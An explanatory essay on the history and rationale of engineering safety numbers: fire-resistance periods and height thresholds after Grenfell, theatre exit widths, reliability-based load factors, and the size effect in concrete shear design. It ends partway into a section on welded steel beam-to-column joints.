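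The required periods of fire resistance also grew. A 35 m block of flats in England needed 60 minutes under the 1952 by-laws, 90 from 1965 and 120 from 1992. Scotland introduced the 90-minute period first, and its advisory committee said it "gave substance" to a finer classification of buildings. England appears to have copied it for consistency. In 1990, Ian Smith wrote about the proposed English changes and pointed out that a fire is no more severe in a tall building than in a low one. He regarded the additional minutes as a larger factor of safety, which made sense because people in tall buildings take longer to escape or may stay inside. But he noted that the proposals did not indicate what level of safety was required.

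### The height limits

The 120 minutes of fire resistance for buildings over 30 m seems to come from London's fire rules rather than from a risk analysis. Those rules let the council demand extra precautions above 100 feet (30 m), and its guidance set 120 minutes for offices of that height. The national rules went no higher than 90. When officials tried to combine the two systems around 1991, the national advisory committee and London's district surveyors disagreed over how much protection to require. Law and Bisby conclude that they compromised by adopting London's 120 minutes in the national guidance for tall buildings.

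The 100-foot threshold was set more for daylight than for fire safety. An Act of 1894 limited London's buildings to 80 feet above the street, plus two storeys in a sloping roof, so that light and air could reach the pavement. In practice this allowed about 100 feet. Opponents of taller buildings also pointed out that the fire brigade could not throw an effective jet of water any higher. In 1935 a review committee dismissed the fire objection and set the limit at 100 feet to protect the light in the street. The threshold entered fire regulation because the council could then ask for extra fire precautions in anything taller.

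The 18 m limit is 60 feet in metric units and comes from firefighting in the 1850s. James Braidwood, the head of London's fire service, lobbied for an Act of 1855 that limited a single compartment to 216,000 cubic feet, the volume of a cube with 60-foot sides. Sixty feet was supposedly the largest size that firefighters could tackle with any success. The Act came six years before the Tooley Street fire of 1861, in which Braidwood died, although engineers often trace the rule to that fire.

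In 1894 London made 60 feet a height limit as well and required additional means of escape above it. The brigade's wheeled ladder reached only 50 feet, so an Act of 1905 lowered the limit to 50 feet. By 1952 the Fire Grading Committee was working with a ladder that reached 42 feet at a safe angle. But the 60-foot limit returned in later codes as 18 m, and in 2000 it replaced a 20 m limit in the English guidance on fire resistance, where it is still in use.

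England has since attached more duties to the 18 m threshold. After the fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in 2017, Parliament classed residential buildings of at least 18 m or seven storeys as "higher-risk" and regulated them more strictly. The public inquiry into the fire, in a passage quoted by Falcon Chambers, called a definition by height alone "essentially arbitrary in nature". The inquiry considered the building's use more relevant, particularly whether vulnerable people were likely to live there.

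The Building Safety Regulator then reviewed the definition. According to Tulloch's *Key Takeaways From The Third Grenfell Progress Report* (2026), the government published the findings on 17 December 2025 and kept the height limit, with a promise of continuing review. The law firm Forsters, in *Grenfell Tower Inquiry*, interprets this as choosing what is workable over what is ideal. The UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) marks the inquiry's recommendation as complete, which is accurate because the inquiry had asked only for a review. Inside Housing's *Two evacuation lifts to be required in high rises* reports that the regulator has also proposed at least two evacuation lifts in every new block above 18 m. The lifts would let people who can't use stairs leave without waiting for firefighters, but that need has no obvious connection with a height of 18 m.

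### The evacuation time

The required exit widths in British theatres were calculated to let the audience leave in two and a half minutes. *Why fire evacuation exit advice is based on false premises* (Sandland-Taylor, 2022) traces this time to a fire at the Empire Palace Theatre in Edinburgh in 1911. Ten performers died, but all 3,000 people in the auditorium got out. A Home Office manual of 1934 and the second fire grading report, of 1952, both cited the evacuation and gave its time as about two and a half minutes. The 1952 report also relied on measurements of how long theatres took to empty on ordinary nights.

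The report's assumed flow rate was 40 people a minute through each 525 mm of exit width, about the breadth of one person's shoulders. At that rate, 100 people could pass through each width in two and a half minutes, so an audience of 3,000 would need 30 such widths, or nearly 16 m of exits, to leave in that time.

The time itself is doubtful. According to a May 1911 newspaper account in the archive Papers Past, the theatre emptied in four minutes. If that is correct, the mistake made the rule safer, because at 160 people per width the same audience would have needed only 19 widths, or 10 m.

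A bigger problem is that the number leaves out the conditions that helped the Edinburgh audience escape. The staff held monthly fire drills, and ushers showed people to the exits. The stage manager had the orchestra play the national anthem, which audiences then knew as the signal to leave. Sandland-Taylor also credits the fire curtain with holding back the smoke, though according to a University of Birmingham account it jammed on the way down. In other fires, people have often waited for more information before moving and then headed for the door they came in by, whereas the calculation assumes that they set off at once and use every exit.

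The exit widths in Approved Document B still reflect the evacuation time and the flow rate, though the document no longer states either. It allows 220 people through an exit 1,050 mm wide, close to the 200 calculated from the 1952 figures. Sandland-Taylor thinks the widths have usually been adequate because most fires leave more than two and a half minutes for escape and people pass through doors faster than the rule assumes. He warns that some fires leave much less time, such as the 2003 Station nightclub fire in Rhode Island, which killed 100 people.

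### Inherited numbers and engineered designs

Margaret Law, one of Britain's leading fire engineers, called such figures magic numbers. Law and Beever (1994) complain in *Magic Numbers And Golden Rules* that regulators accept them without question but hold any engineered alternative to a "disproportionately high standard of proof". The histories of the 18 m and 120-minute rules support the first claim. The second is harder to check, and Law and Beever both worked for Arup, a consultancy that stood to gain from easier approval of engineered designs.

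In *Engineering Fire Safety*, Law (2002) recalls how London officials applied a category without considering the reason for it. The city's by-laws required external walls to resist fire but set no limit on windows, which for centuries had taken up only about 30% of a wall. After the Second World War, officials rejected most of the new lightweight curtain walls for lack of fire resistance. Yet they could accept a wall made entirely of glass, which had almost no fire resistance, because it counted as a window.

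Margaret Law helped replace the rule for spacing buildings in 1963. Her method calculated a safe distance between two buildings from estimates of how much heat one would radiate if it burned and how much the other could receive without catching fire. Regulations could control only the distance from a building to its site boundary, so she halved the result and expected the neighbour to leave the other half. Regulators looked for ways to cheat the method and found it robust. Law and Beever wanted rules like this, with an engineering basis and a stated goal. Performance-based codes later tried to put that idea into practice.

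Regulators prefer plain numbers for practical reasons. An official can check a 60-minute fire resistance rating against a test certificate, whereas an engineered design needs a reviewer who understands it. HKA's *Time to set new fire safety benchmarks* cites Brian Meacham's findings that local authorities lacked the resources to review significant designs fully and that fire engineers varied widely in competence. *A Review of Sociological Issues in Fire Safety Regulation* (Spinardi et al., 2016) questions whether the people who design and approve buildings are always justified in their confidence in fire safety knowledge, given the assumptions involved. Ewen's *Why red tape saves lives* offers a historical argument, describing how fatal fires led Britain to adopt more prescriptive laws between the late 1950s and the 1970s.

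The furnace test has also worked better than its critics might have expected. Kunio Kawagoe, a pioneer of fire science, hoped to abolish it, but Law and Bisby judge it good enough for most buildings and most fires. A structure that survives a long furnace test usually has qualities that help in a real fire. Serious collapses have been rare, but so have severe fires, which weakens the evidence for the test. The failures Law and Bisby list involved effects that the test doesn't reproduce. A Swiss car park, for example, collapsed as it cooled. They add that the rules never define an ordinary building, so a designer can't easily tell when the numbers no longer apply.

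In 2001 Scotland tried to remove the false precision by replacing the minutes in its guidance with three durations: "short" for buildings below 7.5 m, "medium" up to 18 m and "long" up to 60 m. Anything taller fell outside the guidance. Paul Stollard, the civil servant behind the change, told Law and Bisby in 2020 that "we must get away from numbers" because people took the minutes to mean how long a building would last in a fire. The new words make that mistake less likely, and they bring back something very like Sachs's three classes. But a designer who reads "short" instead of "30 minutes" still can't tell that the building isn't expected to survive burnout.

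## What reliability theory says a safety factor does

Archives can show how a committee arrived at a factor of 1.5 or a fire rating of 60 minutes, but not how much protection the number gives. Older codes might keep the stress in a structure below 60% of the yield stress, a factor of 5/3. The engineer Bruce Ellingwood writes in *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a retrospective for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that such a factor was a value judgment based on experience, and that nobody knew the risk of failure that came with it. Engineers can use reliability theory to calculate the probability of failure, but they need to know how widely loads and strengths vary as well as their averages.

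### The reliability index

Let R be the strength of a part and S the load on it. Nobody knows either value exactly in advance, so the theory treats both as random variables. The part fails if the load exceeds the strength, meaning the difference Z = R − S is negative.

If R and S are independent and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), then Z is normal too. Its average is μR − μS, the difference between the average strength and the average load. Subtracting one independent variable from another adds their variances, so the standard deviation of Z is √(σR² + σS²). The reliability index, β, is the number of standard deviations between the average of Z and zero:

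β = (μR − μS) / √(σR² + σS²)

The chance of failure, written Φ(−β), is the share of the bell curve that lies more than β standard deviations below its average. It is about 2 in 100 when β is 2, 1 in 1,000 when β is 3, and 3 in 100,000 when β is 4.

Suppose that two kinds of rod both have an average strength of 200 kN and carry an average load of 100 kN. Each has a safety factor of 2, measured between the averages. They differ only in scatter, which here means the standard deviation as a percentage of the average:

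| Scatter in strength | Scatter in load | σR | σS | β | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 20 kN | 20 kN | 100 ÷ 28.3 = 3.5 | 2 in 10,000 |
| 20% | 30% | 40 kN | 30 kN | 100 ÷ 50 = 2.0 | 2 in 100 |

The second rod is more than a hundred times as likely to fail. A designer could lower the first rod's factor to 1.5 before it became as risky as the second. The second rod would need a factor of about 4.1 to be as safe as the first.

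### Unequal risks under one code

Differences of this kind arise even among structures that meet the same code. Ellingwood, Theodore Galambos, James MacGregor and Allin Cornell describe two roofs in *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58* (1980), a report for the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST). Both are concrete and designed for the same snow load and allowable stresses, but one is a heavy beam-and-slab roof and the other a light folded plate. The heavy roof is less likely to fail because a larger share of its load is its own weight, which engineers can predict closely.

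The report's data allow a similar comparison for the steel rod in the first section, which AISC's single factor of 1.67 gave a yield strength of 167 kN for a load of 100 kN. On average, dead load is 5% above its calculated value, with a scatter of 10%. The highest live load in 50 years averages about the value in the load standard then in draft, with a scatter of 25%. Steel tension members yield on average at 5% above their nominal strength, with a scatter of 11%. If every variable is normal, the results are:

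| Rule | Make-up of the 100 kN | Nominal strength | β | Chance of yielding in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single factor, 1.67 | 25 kN dead, 75 kN live | 167 kN | 2.7 | 3 in 1,000 |
| Single factor, 1.67 | 75 kN dead, 25 kN live | 167 kN | 3.3 | 5 in 10,000 |
| Load and resistance factors | 25 kN dead, 75 kN live | 167 kN | 2.7 | 3 in 1,000 |
| Load and resistance factors | 75 kN dead, 25 kN live | 144 kN | 2.5 | 7 in 1,000 |

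Under the single factor, the rod that carries mostly dead load is about six times safer than the other, though no one intended this. Separate load and resistance factors remove that extra safety and, on these simplified assumptions, slightly more, but the two rods end up closer in safety.

A single safety factor can be much more misleading when one load counteracts another. The National Bureau of Standards report gives the example of a wall whose weight presses on its base with 400 pounds per square inch (psi) while the wind pulls on one edge with 500 psi. The net tension is 100 psi, so if the material can take 200 psi, the wall appears to have a safety factor of 2. But a wind load only 20% above the design value raises the pull to 600 psi and the net tension to 200 psi, and the wall cracks. According to the report, engineers have blamed this effect for the collapse of the cooling towers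 at Ferrybridge in England.

### How literally to take the probabilities

Failures come from the far ends of the two distributions, where there are few measurements. The shape that an engineer assumes for the curves therefore matters a great deal. Strength can't be negative, so engineers often use a lognormal distribution, which has no values below zero. When the scatter is small, the index is then approximately

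β = ln(μR / μS) / √(VR² + VS²)

where V is the scatter as a fraction of the average. For the first rod, with scatter of 10% and 20%, this gives 0.693 ÷ 0.224 = 3.1 and a failure chance of about 1 in 1,000. The normal curve gave 2 in 10,000 for the same averages and the same scatter.

The method of calculation can matter as much. The four engineers used an older method to calculate β for a steel beam in two ways. Comparing the bending moment on the beam with the moment it could carry gave 3.97, and comparing the stress with the yield stress gave 4.28. Both comparisons describe the same physical condition, yet they imply chances of failure of about 4 in 100,000 and 1 in 100,000. A newer method, which avoids this inconsistency and also accounts for the shape of each distribution, gave 5.14, or about 1 in 7 million.

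For such reasons the National Bureau of Standards report calls Φ(−β) a "notional" probability when the true distributions are unknown. It recommends using the number only to compare designs, and only if the engineer handles the statistics the same way for each. It also defines failure as reaching a limit state, a condition in which the part no longer does its job. A beam that has begun to yield has reached a limit state, but the building may still stand because neighbouring members and even the cladding can carry some of the load. A β of 3 therefore doesn't mean that one building in a thousand will collapse.

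### How the American load factors were calibrated

By the late 1970s the committees for steel, concrete and other materials were separately developing rules based on probability. If each had chosen its own load factors, an engineer designing a steel frame with concrete floors would have had to calculate the same loads in two ways. Ellingwood agreed in 1978 to lead the work on a common set of load factors, and the other three joined him at the Bureau in the summer of 1979.

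The four engineers first needed a target for β. NIST's retrospective lists three possible sources: past designs that have proved acceptable, a consensus of the profession, or an order from a legislature or regulator. The engineers used the first. They calibrated the new factors by calculating β for members that just satisfied the codes of the 1970s, then choosing factors that would give similar values.

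The old codes turned out to be very uneven. The chances in the last column follow from β and are notional:

| Member designed to the codes of the 1970s | Main loads | β | Φ(−β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel beam, Los Angeles | Dead, live and earthquake | 1.5 | 7 in 100 |
| Concrete beam in shear, minimum reinforcement | Dead and live | 2.0 | 2 in 100 |
| Steel tension member, yielding | Dead and live | 2.5 | 6 in 1,000 |
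| Factory-made prestressed concrete beam | Dead and live | 3.6 | 2 in 10,000 |
| Brick wall, uninspected workmanship | Dead and live | 4.7 | 1 in a million |
| Brick wall, inspected workmanship | Dead and live | 7.4 | 1 in 15 trillion |

No survey of real walls could confirm a figure like 1 in 15 trillion. The table is more useful for judging whether the codes had clear priorities. By its figures, they made brick walls billions of times safer than steel tension members, a difference that no committee had intended and that would be hard to defend.

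The engineers chose a target β of 3.0 for dead load with live load or snow, 2.5 when wind was included, and 1.75 for earthquakes. These were close to the values for common beams and columns, which the profession generally considered satisfactory. The engineers intended the new rules to produce designs "essentially the same, in an overall sense" as the old ones. They explained that codes evolve and that committees should change them cautiously.

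The new system's lower target for wind left open the old question of why codes allowed higher stresses under wind. The National Bureau of Standards report attributes the lower reliability under wind to the one-third increase in allowable stress, or an equivalent reduction in load, which every code in the study permitted. The calculation already allowed for two of the three explanations that Ellifritt had collected for that increase. It combined the highest wind with an everyday live load, because the two peaks rarely coincide, and it raised the strength of steel members by 10% to account for the speed of loading. Even so, β fell to about 2 where wind was the main load. On these data, the two explanations can't account for the whole increase. Either engineers had accepted less safety against wind, or real buildings had some protection that the calculation missed.

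The engineers didn't try to decide which, but offered the profession four options: show that the usual wind and earthquake calculations were conservative, show that buildings were safer than necessary under ordinary loads, explain why less safety was appropriate in wind and earthquakes, or raise the loads. They saw arguments for and against each option and thought the whole profession should debate them. Meanwhile, they carried over the lower values because structures did not seem to be having problems.

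### Why the live-load factor is 1.6

With targets in place, the engineers could calculate the strength that each combination of loads required. No single set of factors could hit the target for every ratio of live to dead load, so they looked for the set that came closest. They minimised

Σ pᵢ (Rᵢ* − Rᵢ)²

where Rᵢ* is the strength that gives exactly the target β in situation i, Rᵢ is the strength that the fixed factors would require, and pᵢ is a weight for how common the situation is. For steel, the largest weight, 35%, went to members carrying twice as much live load as dead load. The weights were the engineers' best estimates, without extensive data behind them.

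The result for dead load was a factor of about 1.10. The engineers doubted that the profession would accept a factor that low, so they set it at 1.2. The best live-load factor depended on the material: 2.10 for steel beams, 1.83 and 1.61 for concrete beams with two grades of reinforcement, 1.38 for laminated timber, and as much as 4.10 for brick walls. The engineers needed a single factor for live load and snow that would keep the resistance factors for steel and concrete beams in a convenient range, around 0.80 to 0.85. Both 1.6 and 1.7 did this, and they chose 1.6 to give the committees for each material a little more freedom.

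There is a recorded reason why the rod's designer multiplies live load by 1.6, although the specification doesn't give it. The reason is partly statistical and partly a wish for one simple number that every committee could use. The factor also makes little sense without the resistance factor it is paired with, which in the report is 0.78 for a steel beam with a target β of 3. *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach*, a paper by the NASA engineers Larsen and Raju, quotes 0.90 from the American steel manual. The steel committee must have accepted a lower β or assumed stronger beams than the Bureau did. It was free to do either, because the Bureau left the choice of reliability to the experts on each material.

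The new load factors entered the national standard, which later became ASCE 7, in 1982. In *Probability Based Load Criteria*, Galambos, Ellingwood and colleagues (1982) also published the study's assessment of existing practice so that other engineers could examine it. Two decades later, NIST reported that the criteria had needed only minor changes, and the combination 1.2D + 1.6L is still in use.

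Calibration preserved the results of experience without explaining them. If a committee of the 1920s had set an allowable stress low because it distrusted the steel of the time, the 1979 calculation would have given a high β but not the reason for it. The β of 7.4 for brick walls could be pure waste, or bricklayers and code-writers could have been guarding against something that laboratory tests on good walls don't reveal. The calculation can't distinguish these explanations, so anyone who lowered the safety factor for brick to match the reliability of steel would be assuming that the excess was waste. The Bureau's engineers avoided that assumption by letting each material keep its own level of reliability.

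Calibration also assumes that existing designs are about right. Larsen and Raju describe the old practice as "assumed successfully safe and economical". A building's survival is weaker evidence that it is economical than that it is safe, since a building twice as strong as it needs to be also stays up. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* points out that engineers learn little from structures in service. They rarely know the actual stresses or monitor deflections, and because most structures don't collapse, they generally don't know the real reserves of strength. Engineers who design water pipes and spillways can observe how their work performs much more easily.

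### The case for explicit probabilities

Alfred Freudenthal, Cornell and other theorists wanted engineers to choose a level of risk and derive the factors from it. Cornell proposed a code on this basis in 1969. Because loads and strengths vary, every factor leaves some chance of failure, whether or not anyone has calculated it. A committee that makes the risk explicit can demand more reliability where a failure would do more harm, and it can revise a factor when new data arrive.

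American practice now does some of this. Larsen and Raju report that the 2010 edition of ASCE 7 lists acceptable chances of failure by consequence. Structures that pose little risk to life and would not fail suddenly may have an annual chance of failure of up to 1.25 in 10,000, which corresponds to a β of 2.5 over 50 years. For essential facilities whose failure could endanger a community, the limit is 1 in 10 million, with a β of 4.5. Steel designers use a target β of about 3.0 for members but 4.5 for the connectors between them. A stronger connection costs little compared with the damage its failure could do. However, the National Bureau of Standards report describes the lower target probability of failure for connections, about 1/300 of that for members, as arbitrary.

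Ellingwood also argues in the NIST retrospective that setting factors by judgment works while a technology is stable or changes slowly enough for committees to learn from experience. When materials and methods change quickly, each correction may come only after a disaster. He cites the earthquakes, hurricanes and roof collapse that the Bureau investigated in the late 1960s and 1970s, which exposed deficiencies in the codes. A probability calculation still requires experience, because someone has to measure the loads and strengths, but engineers can gather those data without waiting for buildings to fail.

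Spacecraft designers have only partly adopted reliability methods. They often use simulations to find a launch load that should be exceeded only about once in 800 cases, then multiply it by a fixed factor such as 1.4. Larsen and Raju note that NASA has set no target for reliability against structural failure, so even a carefully estimated load doesn't lead to a known risk of failure. NASA once came closer to using separate factors, when it needed to lighten the shuttle's External Tank. Engineers averaged two factors, 1.25 for the predictable part of the load and 1.4 for the rest, weighting each by its share of the total. With 75% of the load predictable, the combined factor was 0.75 × 1.25 + 0.25 × 1.4 ≈ 1.29.

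Raju and colleagues recommended that NASA study whether probabilistic methods could replace traditional safety factors, because such methods might allow lower factors at the same overall reliability. Larsen and Raju prefer load and resistance factors as the next step. Few structural engineers specialize in statistics, and a full probability analysis of every part would slow an already unwieldy design process. The research behind the load and resistance factors for steel buildings took seven years, but afterwards ordinary designers only had to multiply by the published factors.

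### Uncertainties without numbers

Doorn and Hansson, in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, argue that the two approaches complement each other. They consider probabilistic analysis useful for deciding which hazards to tackle first and judging how much a safety measure helps. But they think the uncertainties in most applications are too great for it to give an objective probability of failure. They also consider safety factors indispensable against dangers that have no meaningful probability.

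A rod's spare strength is available against any overload, even an unforeseen one, whereas a calculated β covers only the variables the analyst included. To replace the factor of 1.5 with a probability, the Air Corps engineers who defended it in 1939 would have needed a probability distribution for shellfire.

Reliability theorists can answer that ignorance can be treated as additional scatter. In the National Bureau of Standards report, if measurements give a scatter of V and the engineer thinks that errors in the model add a further VB, the total is √(V² + VB²). Where data are scarce, the engineer may estimate a standard deviation from a range that past experience suggests will contain about 95% of the values.

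The problem is that the result depends heavily on VB. In the example of the safer rod, strength had a scatter of 10%. If an engineer adds 15% for doubts about the strength formula, the combined figure is 18%, β falls from 3.5 to 2.4, and the chance of failure rises from 2 in 10,000 to nearly 8 in 1,000. Another competent engineer might have added 5% and hardly changed the result. Judgment that once went into the safety factor now goes into VB, where it is easier to examine but no better supported. This supports Doorn and Hansson's view that the probability is not objective. But their objection doesn't help anyone choose the size of a safety factor, and a factor chosen without any estimate of the uncertainty may be far too large or too small.

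A safety factor also doesn't protect against every hazard that lacks a probability. As Zipay and colleagues warned about untested spacecraft, a designer who misunderstands which parts carry the load will apply the factor to the wrong forces. Doorn and Hansson's argument is strongest for an unexpected load on a structure the designer otherwise understands.

### Human error and the missing failures

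A different objection applies to both factors and probabilities. When Europe was introducing codes with partial safety factors, the European counterpart of load and resistance factors, Thorburn and MacArthur thought that too much attention to these factors disguised the real risk. They believed that adjusting the factors affected cost and everyday performance, while the greatest danger to the public came from gross errors in design or construction.

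The standard calculation leaves such errors out. Its data come largely from tests on sound members, and Larsen and Raju describe the goal of calibration as a level of reliability in "error free structures". The data can include ordinary variation in workmanship, as the difference between inspected and uninspected brick walls shows, but errors such as a misread drawing or a missing bar do not follow the same bell curve.

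A small chance of a large error can easily dominate the total. Suppose that one rod in a hundred leaves the workshop at half its intended strength. Instead of 200 kN, it averages 100 kN, the same as the load, so it has an even chance of failing. The other 99 still fail at a rate of 2 in 10,000. Across all the rods, the rate is

0.99 × 0.0002 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0052

or about 5 in 1,000, some 25 times the calculated figure. An engineer who compared the calculated probability with a count of real failures would find a large discrepancy even if every measured load and strength was correct.

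The example also qualifies Thorburn and MacArthur's claim, because a larger factor still helps. With a factor of 2.5 instead of 2, the faulty rods would average 125 kN and fail about 14% of the time, and the overall failure rate would drop to about 1.4 in 1,000. Catching half of the faulty rods by inspection would reduce it only to 2.7 in 1,000. Inspection helps more when someone forgot to install a rod, because no factor can strengthen a missing rod. How much a factor protects against error therefore depends on which errors people make, and the main evidence for this is the surveys of failures discussed later.

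Other omissions make the calculated probability of failure too high. The simplified formulas in codes are often conservative, and *Structural design code of the 21th century*, a research project at the Technical University of Munich, aims to reveal this "hidden safety" and save material. Leaving out load-sharing between members also makes the calculated probability too high. Because these effects offset the effect of human error, a calculated failure rate could match the observed one by accident. Removing the hidden safety would then make buildings riskier unless human error was also reduced.

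Vrouwenvelder (2014) says in *Reliability based structural design* that a reliability analysis should in principle be able to handle every kind of uncertainty. He acknowledges that in practice engineers still use other methods alongside it, including quality assurance to catch mistakes and robustness design to stop the loss of one part from bringing down the rest.

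## Laboratory tests of rules beyond the range they came from

The load factors of 1979 are based on measured strengths, and laboratories mostly test specimens small enough to fit their machines. Researchers later tested two American rules on specimens closer to the size of real structures. One rule gives the shear strength of concrete beams and slabs. The other prescribed how to join steel beams to columns in buildings that must survive earthquakes. Engineers had used both for years with little sign of trouble.

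### A collapse and the rule that followed

A concrete beam overloaded in bending usually sags and cracks well before it breaks, because the steel bars along its underside stretch. In a shear failure, a diagonal crack opens and the concrete on one side slides past the other, often with little warning. Designers guard against this with stirrups, steel bars that run up through the beam and cross any such crack. Where the calculated shear is low enough, codes let designers leave out the stirrups and rely on the concrete alone.

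In the early 1950s American engineers allowed concrete without stirrups a shear stress of 3% of its compressive strength. This stress is the shear force divided by the product of the beam's width and its effective depth, the distance from the compressed face to the main bars. Designers specified 3,000 psi concrete for a warehouse at the Wilkins Air Force Depot in Ohio, so the limit was 90 psi. On 17 August 1955 about 4,000 square feet of its roof fell under its own weight alone. Sherwood, Bentz and Collins, in *Evaluation of Shear Design Methods for Large, Lightly-Reinforced Concrete Beams*, put the stress at failure at about 70 psi, below the rule's limit for everyday use.

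Engineers still disagree about the cause. A case study from the University of North Carolina at Charlotte favours a combination of shear and tension. The roof frames were 400 feet long and their expansion joints had apparently locked, so the concrete came under tension as it shrank and cooled. This would explain why warehouses built to the same plans elsewhere stayed up, and beams that the Portland Cement Association tested under tension and bending broke in the same way. Sherwood and colleagues think it far more likely that the beams were too deep for the rule. A second roof, in Georgia, fell in 1956 even though a revised design had added stirrups, which ought to reduce any effect of depth. But the stirrups made up only about 0.06% of the concrete, below the modern minimum of roughly 0.08% for steel that yields at 60,000 psi. Both explanations may be right, since depth could have weakened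 all the warehouses and tension could then have brought down two of them.

The collapses prompted the American Concrete Institute (ACI), which publishes the main US code for concrete, to revise its shear rules. Anderson (1957), in *Rigid Frame Failures*, admitted that engineers did not fully understand how concrete members transfer shear. An ACI committee therefore fitted a formula to 194 test results, and it entered the code in 1963:

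Vc = 2√f′c × b × d

Vc is the shear force in pounds that the concrete can resist, f′c is its compressive strength in psi, and b and d are the beam's width and effective depth in inches. For 3,000 psi concrete, the formula gives a failure stress of 110 psi at any depth. Although the rule was written in response to the Wilkins collapse, it would have overestimated the strength of the Wilkins beams by more than half. Engineers who blamed the collapse on tension had no reason to find that alarming. The formula was derived from tests on beams with an average effective depth of about 13 inches.

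### Larger beams

Four years later, Kani's *How Safe are Our Large Reinforced Concrete Beams?* (1967) reported tests at the University of Toronto on beams 6, 12, 24 and 48 inches deep. The safety factor of the deepest was about 40% lower than that of otherwise similar small beams. Sherwood and colleagues later broke ten beams about 1.5 m tall and eight one-fifth-scale models. Among the beams without stirrups, the models carried on average 1.08 times the shear calculated by ACI's rule, while the large beams carried only 0.66 times.

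*Shear behaviour of thick slabs* (Collins, Quach and Bentz, 2020) reports the biggest test, on a 48-tonne strip of slab 4 m deep, 250 mm wide and 19 m long between its supports. A companion beam 300 mm deep used concrete from the first of the strip's three truckloads, and had nearly the same percentage of steel and the same ratios of loaded length to depth. The small beam failed at a shear stress of 149 psi and the strip at 53 psi. The strip broke under an applied load of 685 kN, but should have carried 2,615 kN according to ACI's 2014 rule, which is essentially the 1963 rule.

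The explanation lies in the cracks. Their rough faces lock together, because pieces of stone stick out from one side into the other, and this interlock transmits much of the shear. Cracks at mid-depth are further apart in a thick slab, so each one opens wider for the same stretch in the steel. The theory that Collins and colleagues use gives the stress that a crack can transmit as

v = 0.18√f′c ÷ (0.31 + 24w ÷ (a + 16))

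where v and f′c are in MPa, w is the crack width and a the largest stone size, both in millimetres. Shortly before failure, the widest cracks measured 0.2 mm in the small beam and 0.9 mm in the strip. With the strip's concrete (43.2 MPa, 14 mm stone), the formula gives 2.5 MPa for the narrower crack and 1.15 MPa for the wider one. At 3.3 mm the stress falls to 0.4 MPa, about what the strip needed at its critical section, and the cracks were reaching that width as it failed.

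The Toronto engineers have a stake in these results because they developed the theory and helped put it into Canadian and American bridge rules. The Canadian rule's prediction was within 1% of the strip's failure load. However, the drop in strength doesn't depend on their theory, and other groups had reported it. McCain's Purdue University dissertation, *The effect of scale on the resistance of reinforced concrete beams*, cites researchers' warnings about members more than 24 inches deep that have no stirrups.

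A better objection is that the code already protected most such beams. It required stirrups in ordinary beams once the shear passed half the concrete's calculated strength, so a beam without stirrups had a calculated strength at least twice the shear it carried. *ACI 318 Structural Concrete Building Code*, a study of whether the 2005 code needed a size factor, argues that this requirement rules out most of the test beams that fell short. But the code let slabs and footings carry shear up to the full calculated strength without stirrups, and designers of tall buildings often make foundation slabs very thick to avoid needing them.

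### The De la Concorde overpass

On 30 September 2006 a 20-metre section of the De la Concorde overpass in Laval, near Montreal, fell onto the road below. It killed five people and injured six, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Commission recommends Quebec transport ministry changes way it hires engineering companies* (2007). A thick concrete cantilever without shear reinforcement had failed in shear.

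The overpass collapse had several causes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of depth. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Commission reports on causes for Laval overpass collapse* lists the principal causes as badly detailed steel, steel that the builders misplaced, and poor concrete, in which a crack had grown for years. The commission counted the missing shear reinforcement as a contributing cause. Stirrups crossing the crack would have given the slab another way to carry the load. Bridgeweb reports that the commission also found that neither the standards of the 1970s nor those of 2006 addressed the risk of deteriorated concrete in thick slabs without shear reinforcement. The commission wanted the Canadian bridge code to require a minimum amount of shear reinforcement.

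Quebec then looked for similar structures. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Thick concrete slab structures under scrutiny in Quebec* reports that the transport ministry identified 332 with thick slabs and selected 135 for detailed analysis. Those numbers measure how common the design was, not how many bridges were unsafe.

### The size factor of 2019

ACI added a size factor to its 2019 code. Moehle (2019) connects the change to concern in the industry about thick slabs and deep beams. For members without the minimum stirrups and with no force along their length, the rule became

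Vc = 8 × λs × ρ^(1/3) × √f′c × b × d

where ρ is the area of the main steel as a fraction of b × d. The size factor λs, as given in *Development of One-Way Shear Design Provisions of ACI 318-19 for Reinforced Concrete*, is

λs = √(2 ÷ (1 + d/10))

with d in inches and an upper limit of 1. At a depth of 10 inches it is √(2 ÷ 2) = 1, so the rule makes no reduction. At 70 inches it is √(2 ÷ 8) = 0.5, and each square inch of concrete counts for half as much. For concrete of 4,000 psi the two codes give these failure stresses:

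| Effective depth | λs | 2014 simple rule | 2019 rule, 1.5% steel | 2019 rule, 0.65% steel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in. | 1.00 | 126 psi | 125 psi | 94 psi |
| 70 in. | 0.50 | 126 psi | 62 psi | 47 psi |
| 151 in., as in the Toronto strip | 0.35 | 126 psi | 44 psi | 33 psi |

Under the current rule, thickening a slab from 70 to 140 inches raises its calculated strength by 46%, whereas the old rule would have doubled it.

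In *Reliability Evaluation of ACI 318 Strength Reduction Factor for One-Way Shear*, Aguilar, Popok and colleagues (2024) calculated the reliability index β under the 2014 and 2019 codes. For slabs with an effective depth of 45 inches and no stirrups, designed to the limit of the 2014 rule, β was between 0 and 1, which corresponds to a notional chance of failure between 1 in 2 and 1 in 6. The ideal β for a sudden shear failure is 4. The 2019 rule removed most of the difference between thin and thick slabs, but large members without stirrups still fall short of the target.

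Informed Infrastructure's *Code Update* reports a complaint from precast concrete manufacturers that the size factor cuts calculated shear capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, especially in lightly reinforced products. The size factor equals 1 at depths up to 10 inches, so the reduction in shallow products comes from the new term for the amount of steel, which lowers the strength by a quarter at 0.65% steel.

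### The welded steel joint

Designers of steel frames want the beams to yield near the columns in a severe earthquake and absorb energy as they bend, so the joints must hold. Around 1970 Popov and Stephen, at the University of California, Berkeley, bent full-size joints back and forth until they broke. In the version that became popular, welds connected the beam's flanges (its thick top and bottom plates) to the column, and bolts connected the thinner web between the flanges. The beams were 18 and 24 inches deep. Joints with bolted webs did less well than fully welded ones, but engineers judged them adequate.

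The 1988 Uniform Building Code let designers treat this joint as strong enough without testing it, provided the flange welds went through the full thickness of the plate and the web connection met certain strength requirements. The clause set no maximum beam depth. By then designers were concentrating earthquake resistance in fewer frames, with beams 30 or 36 inches deep and much heavier than those in the Berkeley tests.

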